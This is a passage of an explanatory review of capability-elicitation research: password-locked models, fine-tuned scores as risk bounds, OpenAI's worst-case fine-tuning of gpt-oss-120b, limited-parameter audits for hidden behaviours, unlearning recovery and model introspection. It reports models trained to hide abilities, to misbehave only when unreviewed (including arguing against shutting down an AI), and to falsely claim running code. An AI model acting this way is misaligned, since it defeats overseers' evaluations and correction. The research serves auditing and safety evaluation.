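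### Are these locks too easy to remove?

Most of these locks were created by fine-tuning, which may add only a thin "wrapper" over the original ability, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments. If so, recovering the ability by fine-tuning may mainly show that further fine-tuning can reverse earlier fine-tuning, and an ability hidden during pretraining might be much harder to recover.

One result supports this worry. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's poor answers, correctness rose slightly on two of four tasks. Those answers can't have taught the models to do better, so the training must have disturbed the lock. But this effect could explain only a small part of the gains from good demonstrations.

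To test this objection, they trained small networks of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of 32 invented functions. Some networks learned the functions first and were locked later by fine-tuning. Others learned the functions and the lock together, so fine-tuning had no earlier unlocked version to return to. Unlocking this second group took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

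This answers the narrow version of the objection well, but it doesn't settle the broader one, because the networks were tiny and still had a simple rule for when to perform well. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a natural ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. It may also be less prominent inside the model than the abilities they hid, since they had trained most of their models to do well on the hidden task.

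Le and colleagues tried a less artificial lock, using rewards to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The cues varied in wording, so the model could not rely on a fixed phrase. Grafting recovered 99% of the gap when the model only had to choose an option, but failed in three of four usable training runs in a version where the model wrote out its answers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that how easily researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly on how they trained it, so success on one type is weak evidence of success on another.

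### GPT-3.5 and chess

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, studies an ability that nobody had hidden on purpose. It compares two ways of formatting the same moves and shows that the result of fine-tuning can depend on the format. In one, the prompt gives the whole game so far as a single block of standard chess notation. In the other, the user and the model play opposite sides in a conversation, with each move as a separate message.

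Before fine-tuning, the best prompts led to illegal moves about 5% of the time. Among prompts that reliably produced a move, legal or not, the worst led to illegal moves just over 25% of the time. Small changes in wording made a surprising difference. For instance, adding a line with examples of correctly written moves made the results worse.

After fine-tuning on good moves, the wording mattered much less. Copies trained on the single-block format made illegal moves at similar rates and often chose the same move. Copies trained on the conversation format still made clearly more illegal moves, and fine-tuning did not bring their choices closer to those of the single-block copies. A tester who used only the conversation format would have underestimated what the model could do, even after training it on the task.

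None of the fine-tuned copies played legally as often as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. The instruct model made illegal moves 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. But it is a different model, so its score doesn't prove that the chat version had the same ability. More training might also have removed the difference between formats. Still, reading moves from separate messages takes little or no new chess skill, so a developer should try several formats before treating a fine-tuned score as the best a model can do.

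### When a fine-tuned score is not an upper bound

Developers would like to treat the score after fine-tuning as a ceiling on what a model could do once released. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists three conditions this requires. The developer must train on tasks where the model underperforms, underperforming must worsen the training score, and the training must be effective enough to remove the underperformance.

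When demonstrations are poor, a model can underperform without getting a worse training score. If it can do a task better than the people writing its examples, supervised fine-tuning still rewards it for matching those examples. The locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers had this problem. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it also weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, because the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reward training can have the same problem if human graders can't tell an excellent answer from a fairly good one.

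A developer with too few examples may not train on the task where the model hides its ability. Suppose the developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model hides its ability on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half, and training on other tasks may not recover the ability, as with Oak. Even on the right task, a handful of examples may be too few if the ability is harder to recover than it was in the password-locked models.

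A model may also have a better strategy than the one in the demonstrations. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it worse. Reward training lets the model find its own strategy, but only if it tries that strategy during training. For these reasons, a fine-tuned score is best read as the highest score anyone has reached so far. A low score should reassure a developer only if the demonstrations were good and the testers tried several methods.

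### Fine-tuned models in developers' evaluations

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before releasing it as a model that anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

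They first used rewards to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little effect on its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with mistakes inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges in which it could use a computer terminal.

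The biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability in biology, so the final score reflects both elicitation of existing ability and acquisition of new ability. Separating the two matters little for deciding whether to release the model, because an attacker could do both.

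In cybersecurity, the training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the harder simulated attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early, and training on hacking challenges did little to fix these problems. Supervised fine-tuning and methods that choose among several attempts added no more than 4 points. The researchers estimated from the curve of successes over repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

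The fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" risk threshold. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers conclude that the fine-tuned model did not reach that threshold in either area. Testing a fine-tuned version gives much better evidence than testing only the released one, but Wallace and colleagues accept that they may have missed the model's maximum capability. Their training dataset was fairly small, and their software for running the model was simple. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become.

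Developers have not usually tested this thoroughly. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee reviewed companies' public reports and found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions fine-tuned for specific dangerous tasks, with limited evidence that it was doing so. An approach that takes less work is to test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but without the usual safety training. Anthropic (2026) used several such versions, along with the release candidate, in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6.

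A helpful-only version of a model shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but it may miss an ability hidden in some other way. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak and Cedar to stop refusing. Refusals dropped almost to zero, but neither model recovered its hidden ability, and scores on most tests fell. Earlier researchers had more success with this method, often because their training examples were closer to the tested task.

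### Gains in models with nothing hidden

Tests on password-locked models can measure how often a method misses an ability, but not how often it wrongly indicates one, because every locked model has the ability and any recovery counts as correct. A method that taught every model the task from scratch would get a perfect score. Such teaching is unlikely to explain a large gain in mathematics after training on one demonstration, but it becomes a more plausible explanation as the training set grows.

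Taylor and colleagues also fine-tuned models in which they had hidden nothing. With a single demonstration, one gained 10 points on a science test and another gained 10 points on reasoning questions. Oak gained about 35 points on the cybersecurity challenges, although its password unlocked only 13. The extra 22 points may have come from learning the task, eliciting an ability the lock had not affected, or both. They may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the stage of training that improved the test score most.

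Tic-tac-toe was a clearer case in which a tester who looked only at the score might wrongly conclude that training had revealed a hidden skill. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time. But their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game it had just seen.

Testing models with nothing hidden doesn't measure how often a method credits a model with an ability it lacks, because those models may have had some of the ability all along. Researchers would need models that they know lack it. They could invent a set of functions, teach them to one model and lock them behind a password, and leave them out of another model's training. They would then fine-tune both models on the same demonstrations of some of the functions and test them on the others. The method's rate of false credit would be how often it credited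 the untaught model with the ability.

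## Does fast learning show that the model already had it?

A model that learns a task from a few examples may already have had the ability, or the task may be so easy that any model would learn it quickly. Researchers therefore compare the model with a control, a similar model that they believe lacks the ability. If the model needs less data or fewer trained parameters than the control, they infer that it probably had most or all of the ability before training.

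Fast learning suggests that a model already had a skill only if the model learns faster than a control that never had it. In the children's-story experiment by Jain and colleagues, a model that had seen no plot twists in pretraining went from including twists in 12% of its stories to 31% after 30 training steps. Someone who looked only at that model could have mistaken its quick progress for a hidden skill. Two models trained to hide their ability to write twists started at the same level but reached 44% and 56% in those 30 steps.

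### Training a fraction of the parameters

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turns this inference into a method for auditing models. The auditor writes a few hundred examples of an unwanted behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, which are usually those of a LoRA adapter. Training typically lasts 100 steps. At regular intervals, the model answers new prompts and a second language model scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour.

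Some behaviours are harder to learn than others even when every parameter can change, so Kane and colleagues divide by the score from full training:

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p of the parameters / score after training all of them.

A model that scores 32 with 5% of the parameters and 50 with all of them has a recovered elicitability of 0.64. The auditor then checks whether a control has a lower recovered elicitability. The control can be another model that trains on the same examples but should have no hidden tendency towards the behaviour, or the same model trained on examples of a different behaviour that it should have no tendency towards.

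The fraction can't be too small or too large. Suppose a model with a hidden tendency needs two units of change before it shows the behaviour freely, and a control needs ten. A run distinguishes them only if it produces at least two but fewer than ten units, because less change is too little for either model and more is enough for both. Kane and colleagues found this pattern throughout their experiments, but the best fraction varied, so an auditor has to try several and run the controls at each.

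These updates are large enough to hold the behaviour, unlike the 13-parameter update described earlier. For the larger models, 5% of an adapter is still millions of parameters, enough to teach the behaviour from scratch. All the evidence that the models already had the behaviour therefore comes from the comparison with the controls.

### Models that misbehave when nobody is checking

Kane and colleagues first built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, indicated that nobody would review its answers. The five behaviours were agreeing with faulty reasoning, ignoring a danger the user had mentioned, leaving a list unfinished, arguing against shutting down an AI system, and recommending a tempting choice over a better long-term one. In one example, a user who had not exercised for 12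 years asked where to stay before running a marathon the next month, and the model discussed hotels without mentioning the risk. The control model in each pair learned from the same requests but always behaved well.

The researchers then trained 5% of the parameters on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, with no mention of oversight. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour scored higher than its control. The gap was usually widest when they trained 3–10% of the parameters, but for unfinished lists it was widest at 10–50%.

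They also tried the method without control models, training each misbehaving model on all five sets of examples. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as well as with full training, but learned the others much less well. The exception was the model that left lists unfinished, because none of the five models learned that behaviour easily, including the one that already had it. An auditor who only compared behaviours with each other would have missed it, because it is harder to learn than the rest.

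Other methods failed to tell the paired models apart, but Kane and colleagues tried only ten, and all of them pushed the model to describe or explain its misbehaviour. Some started the model's reply with words such as "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is". Almost any model would continue with an explanation, whether or not it had the fault. An auditor who told the models that nobody would review their answers should have seen the difference at once.

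The models in each pair also differed in more than the hidden behaviour. The misbehaving models were trained on about 7,200 examples and the controls on about 3,600. The controls were also trained to behave well under the prompts that made their partners misbehave. This training may have made them resistant to learning the misbehaviour, which would explain some of their slowness.

### Seven models from AuditBench

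A second experiment makes that explanation less likely because its control was the ordinary Qwen3-14B, which had no extra training against the behaviours. Kane and colleagues compared this control with models from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers had made by training Qwen3-14B to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them. The AuditBench model learned faster in all seven comparisons, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of the adapter was trainable.

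These seven were the easier cases. Kane and colleagues had screened 13 models using criteria they fixed in advance, and kept only those that misbehaved on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger misbehaviour and did so clearly more often than Qwen3-14B. The six they dropped included models trained to flatter users or subtly favour Russian interests. It is still unknown whether the method can find such faint tendencies.

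The training examples showed behaviours that were related to the hidden ones but not identical. A model that invented citations trained on examples that added a wrong author to a real paper. A model that cheated on impossible programming tasks trained on examples that recommended copying from a forbidden answer archive. Fast learning from related examples is useful to an auditor, who will rarely guess a hidden behaviour exactly. But it also weakens the inference that a model already had the behaviour it learned quickly. These models had rarely shown the behaviours in the examples before, and nobody had trained them to. An auditor who took their fast learning as proof of those behaviours would have been wrong, because it pointed to a related tendency.

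### Gemma's distress and Qwen's imaginary code

Kane and colleagues also tested two models without planted behaviours. Soligo and colleagues had found that one, Google's Gemma3-27b-it, tends to write as if in emotional distress after several turns of conversation. The other, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes writes that it has run code when it cannot run any. Chowdhury and colleagues had used a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompt that made Qwen lash out at the user (about a million attempts) or recommend hard drugs (about 920,000 attempts).

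For each model, Kane and colleagues compared the known behaviour with two control behaviours. The table gives the results with 5% of the adapter trained. The starting scores are out of 100.

| Model | Behaviour | Score before training | Recovered elicitability at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Apparent distress | 15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Answering English questions in Greek | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Mentioning birds in almost every sentence | 0 | 0.00 |
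| Qwen | Claiming to have run code | At most 1 | 0.64 |
| Qwen | Lashing out in anger | At most 1 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | Recommending hard drugs | At most 1 | 0.00 |

Gemma's 0.89 overstates the difference, because the model already showed some distress before training. Its score rose from 15 to 35 with 5% of the adapter and to 39 with all of it, so even the untrained model would have had a ratio of 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting the starting score from both figures gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15), or about 0.83. The score under full training also peaked at 61 after 20 steps, and 5% of the adapter produced only 43% of the increase to that peak. Both corrected figures are still far above those for Greek and birds.

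With 15–25% of its adapter trained, Gemma showed about as much distress as after full training. This was not true of Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which do not normally express distress.

The Qwen result is easier to interpret because all three behaviours started near zero and an independent search had already shown which one to expect. Anger first appeared when 10% of the adapter was trainable, and drug recommendations at 15%. But a false claim to have run code can appear in an otherwise normal, polite answer, whereas insults and drug recommendations are far from how an assistant usually writes, and developers train models to avoid them. Qwen might therefore have learned the false claims sooner even without a hidden tendency. Using the same examples to train a similar model that never makes such claims would help to rule this out, but Kane and colleagues did not run that control.

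### Tendencies and abilities

The models could already perform all of these behaviours. Gemma can presumably write Greek, yet it did not begin to answer English questions in Greek until Kane and colleagues trained 10% of the adapter. This slowness shows that Gemma had little tendency to answer in Greek, but it does not show whether Gemma knows the language. The method therefore measures how close a model is to doing something without being asked, while the random-parameter experiment by Donoway and colleagues was about abilities.

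The method is still a proof of concept as an audit tool. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, and they have not measured how often it misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that is not there. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour, so the method cannot find a problem that nobody has thought of. When it does detect a behaviour, it does not show which situations trigger that behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues' search took far more work, but it produced prompts that a developer could examine.

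### Facts that a model half knows

For facts, researchers can look for traces of knowledge before training and then measure how fast the model learns each fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asking each question with ten different prompts and collecting 17 answers per prompt. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. By the time the model had learned most of the known facts during fine-tuning, it had learned only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all the facts in both groups.

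*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) measured the difference in speed by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. The numbers are arbitrary, so a model cannot work them out. The model gave the right number for 2.8% of the terms before training and had learned 71.9% after 20 epochs.

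They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if, before training, at least one of 50 random samples contained the right number. The model learned these terms in 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of speed. Among terms not yet learned, the model learned those with latent knowledge at about 2.6 times the rate of the rest (the hazard ratio), averaged over training and adjusted for how common the terms and numbers were in medical sources.

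This supports the inference, but an auditor has to infer prior knowledge from fast learning, which is the reverse direction. The reported percentages imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 terms. At its fastest, it learned about 21% of these per epoch, or about 13 terms. It learned the other 740 more slowly, at a peak of 9.7% per epoch in epoch 4, but that is about 70 terms. Most of the terms it learned at that point were therefore ones it had never got right in 50 samples. When few facts are latent, many of the facts a model learns quickly will not be latent, even if it does learn latent facts faster.

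The model may have had latent knowledge of some of those terms, since 50 samples can easily miss a rare success. Final scores are even weaker evidence of latent knowledge than learning speed, because by epoch 20 the model had learned 69.7% of the terms without latent knowledge, compared with 98.4% of those with it.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Testing the model on facts that are not in the training data and cannot be guessed from it keeps training from supplying the answers. Any improvement must then come from what the model already knew, or from something general such as the question format. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did this with a second catalogue, of terms about genes. They trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It got only 22 of these (5.8%) right at any point during 20 epochs, and they were mostly terms for which it had latent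 knowledge. It also went wrong at least once on 24 of the 43 terms it had known at the start. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on unknown test facts stayed between 0.4% and 3.2%, whichever kind of fact they trained on.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced this design to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Earlier researchers had measured how quickly a model relearned knowledge it was supposed to have lost. Deeb and Roger objected that if a model recovers a fact after, say, 200 steps of retraining, nobody knows whether that is fast, and the retraining may have taught it the fact again.

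They used sets of facts such as the years of twentieth-century events. After applying an unlearning method to a whole set, they retrained the model on four fifths of it, 628 questions, and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing when one event happened should not help with another, but if unlearning has only taught the model to hold back this kind of fact, practice on some of them may bring back the rest. They measured

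recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every tested unlearning method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact, so most of those facts were evidently still in the model after unlearning.

The recovery rate is somewhat inflated because the questions were multiple choice. Suppose the original model scores 70% and guessing scores 25%. A model that could only guess would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still a large recovery, at 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

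Others have since used the same design. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) started with unlearned models that scored 0% on the facts they were meant to forget. After retraining on a tenth of those facts, the most affected model scored above 60% on the rest. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) retrained on unrelated data instead, which restored almost all of the lost performance.

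A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact might be hidden in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not recover the others. To test a milder version of this problem, they trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

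### Controls that never saw the facts

The design assumes that training on one group of facts teaches nothing about the other. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this can be false even when the facts concern different people. They used a set of questions about invented authors and Phi-1.5, a model released before the questions existed. Fine-tuning the model on 100 to 500 of the questions clearly raised its accuracy on others it had never seen. The model could not already have had this knowledge, so it must have learned from patterns in the questions, such as what a right answer tends to look like.

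*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same problem with a model trained on the invented authors but not on the facts it was later tested on. The model still answered a considerable portion of the questions correctly, including some that would be hard to guess.

One way to check this is to give the same retraining to a model that never saw any of the facts. Deeb and Roger did this for a set of random birthdays, which the original model had learned in fine-tuning, and the control model reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above guessing. Two of the three unlearning methods left recovery rates below 35% on the birthdays. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a model that had never seen them would have a recovery rate of about 32%, so these two methods may have removed most of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger had no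 such control for the facts from pretraining, because any comparable model would have read about the same events.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses a more closely matched control. The researchers repeat a model's additional training exactly, leaving out only the target facts, so the control has had the same practice in everything else. They did this for 45 combinations of model and random seed, all with small to mid-sized models. Making such a control for something learned in pretraining would mean repeating the pretraining, which is far too expensive for a large model.

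Controls can also show that slow learning does not prove a capability was absent. *UNO* (2025) made image generators unlearn one type of image, then tried to restore it. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than the control, a model retrained without those images. The unlearning had apparently made them resistant to relearning, so a tester who judged by speed alone would have concluded that they knew less about the removed images than a model that had never seen them. With photographs of faces, the unlearned models recovered more than the control.

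### Abilities that share their parts

Abilities are much harder to split into unrelated halves. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example. A model that trains on half of a set of programming problems learns methods that help with the other half, so its success on that other half could come from the training. For most abilities, testers can only compare how fast models learn.

Related skills can easily make those comparisons misleading. A model that has only the parts of an ability, as in the invented-biography experiments, may learn to combine them faster than a control without the parts, and a tester could wrongly conclude from that speed that the model already had the combined ability. The AuditBench models likewise learned behaviours that nobody had given them, because they had learned something similar.

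A better control would have the related skills and lack only the ability in question. In a test for a hidden ability to plan a multi-stage cyberattack, for example, the control should be about as good as the tested model at programming and ordinary planning. If the tested model still learns from far fewer examples than the control, a hidden ability becomes a much more likely explanation. Developers could build such controls for small models by choosing the training data. For a large model, the nearest substitute is usually another developer's model with similar scores on the related skills, but its training data may differ in ways that nobody outside the two companies can check.

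## Introspection as a case where all three methods have been tried

In this research, introspection roughly means a model reporting on its own internal states. Researchers have tested for it by prompting, by fine-tuning, and by watching for reports that nobody requested. Introspection is a hard case because training can change what the test measures. Unlike the answer to a sum, the right answer to a question about a model's internal state may be different after training. Training may also build a new connection between the state and the report, or teach the model a fact about itself that it can repeat without drawing on the state.

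*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about itself as introspective. The report must be accurate, but accuracy is not enough, because a model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model just because its developer trained it to. The report must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must have registered the state internally before reporting it, though the evidence for this last condition is only indirect.

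### Asking about an injected concept

Lindsey used activation steering to put known concepts into Claude models, so that he would know what a correct report would be. He derived a direction for each of 50 words from the model's activity after the prompt "Tell me about [word]". He then injected the direction in a new conversation, whose prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. He counted a response as a success only if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

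At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. The same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreeing does not explain the result.

Lindsey did not train the models for this task, but the developer's training affected the result. Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none did better than chance overall. Some older production models tended to decline the task, and helpful-only versions of them did better, so a low score from a production model may reflect a tendency to decline. However, some helpful-only versions also gave many false reports.

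In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which detection appears. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage, still could not distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after supervised fine-tuning. It was first able to do so after preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

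The researchers reproduced this effect with 5,000 ordinary preference pairs. The model reported real injections 14.4 percentage points more often than it gave false reports after training on these pairs, but 13.5 points less often after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. No single subject in the preference data was necessary, so the model did not need examples of injected thoughts.

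Macar and colleagues write that preference training can "elicit" detection, but they find that the circuit behind it is absent from the base model, which sounds more like acquisition. Base models look more capable on a different task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The base version of OLMo 3 32B chose correctly in 89.6% of trials, where guessing would give 11.1%.

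That question presupposes a change, so a tendency to give false alarms doesn't hurt the model's performance. Preference training may mainly teach a model when to say no. The comparison is loose, though, because the change was four times the size of the model's typical activity. When the researchers made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

Post-training can also suppress detection. When Macar and colleagues removed a refusal-related direction from Gemma's activity, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. This is good evidence that the removal elicited an ability the finished model already had, since it is hard to see how removing a direction could teach detection. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on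 concepts not used in its training, with no increase in false reports.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) also found signals of an injection in a model's middle layers, but these signals dropped sharply before the output. They suggest three possible causes: post-training that discourages such claims, text learned in pretraining, and the unfamiliarity of the question. Their experiments do not test which is right.

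It is also unclear what the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the available answers included one saying that someone had manipulated the text, the models could not reliably distinguish these trials from real injections. These models may only be reporting that something is unusual. If so, their success is little evidence that they could report on ordinary processing.

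### Confidence reports and delegation

Confidence is a more natural subject than injected concepts, because a model is more or less uncertain about an answer whether or not researchers interfere. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* studies Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with how its probability is spread over the possible answers when it answers the same question separately. In the other, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or hand it over.

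The hypothesis is that the model already has a weak internal signal of uncertainty and that training connects this signal to its reports and decisions. It leads to four predictions. Before training on the task, the model's stated confidence should partly match its uncertainty. Training on one task should improve performance on the other. Training should also make it easier for a linear probe to read uncertainty from the model's activations while the model reports its confidence. Changing the activations that carry the signal should change the report.

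The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved after instruction training and again after LoRA fine-tuning. Training on the Delegate Game also improved confidence reports, although the game's labels were only "answer" or "delegate". Interventions on the model's activity changed its stated confidence but barely affected the accuracy of its answers.

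The match before training and the transfer between tasks are the best evidence that the signal was latent. The prediction about the probe is less useful, because uncertainty should also become easier to read if training creates the signal. The interventions show that the reports depend on internal activity, but researchers would have to find the same dependence before training to show that training did not create it.

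A model might also judge its chances of answering correctly from the wording of a question, as a student might expect a long question to be hard. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) therefore controls for such surface cues. With these controls, the model's decisions in the Delegate Game in most cases tracked the uncertainty in its answers more closely than its stated confidence did. A tester who only asked for a confidence rating could therefore miss some of what the model's decisions show.

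### Preferences that nobody described

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models new preferences and asked the models to describe them. They invented 100 agents, each choosing between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. Each agent gave random weights between −100 and 100 to five attributes, and chose the option with the higher value of

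U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where w is a weight and x is the attribute's value, scaled to its normal range. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, a condo at the top of both ranges would score 40 on these two attributes, and an equally large one with the lowest ceilings would score 80.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights. They used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo does not explain the result.

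A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained each model on correct reports for half of the agents and tested it on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reports then accounted for about 55% of the variation.

Reports about agents that did not appear in any of the training also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The training could not have supplied facts about these agents, so it must have taught or brought out something more general. But the models were using their ordinary preferences here, which common sense can partly predict. Some of the improvement could come from better guesses about what people usually want, or from a better idea of how to express a weight as a number.

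### A self-description to look up

Singh and colleagues object that fine-tuning may have taught the model a description of the preferences as well as the preferences themselves. A model trained on Macbeth's choices might learn that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and retrieve this when asked. Its report would then be accurate even if it did not monitor how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that their models introspected.

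*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model can learn to give accurate reports in this way. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use a randomly assigned word as the first or second word of its answer to each of 500 questions. They then asked it what its first or second word would be. The model became better at naming the right word, although it had never been trained on questions about itself. It may just have learned to associate each question with a word and repeated it. The researchers also limited its output to the 50 words used in training, which made the task easier.

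The same paper reports a test without fine-tuning, in which models predicted features of their own responses, such as the word in a given position. On average, they did better than other models predicting the same responses. Fine-tuning can't have stored the answers here, but a model may partly work out its response and read off the requested word. This would give it an advantage over other models without requiring it to monitor its own thinking.

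More recent work on trained preferences makes a separately stored description less likely. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B on choices by 100 agents and never on reports. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model evidently learned to make the choices before it could describe them accurately.

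They then trained small adapters on single agents and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

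A description used only for reports would not produce this overlap. But one stored preference, such as "Gregor Samsa wants a quiet washing machine", could guide both the choice and the report. The model would then use the same information for both tasks without observing itself make the choice. The two groups' scores also overlap, so one model's low score is weak evidence that its reports are inaccurate.

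In another experiment, Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, and the model learned to choose well but not to report its preferences accurately. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. The later layers had not changed in those runs, so they could probably already put preferences into words when the information reached them in a suitable form. If so, training supplied the preferences, but the model had at least part of the ability to describe them before training.

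### Reports that nobody asks for

The evidence is thinnest for spontaneous reports. When Lindsey removed the explanation of thought injection and asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Macar and colleagues found fewer detections and more false reports when they left out the explanation. Even these prompts contain a cue, because they ask about something unusual.

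In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's output as if the model had written it, and then asked about it. The model usually said the word was an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended when he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity. This is closer to a practical use of introspection, but the model was still responding to a question.

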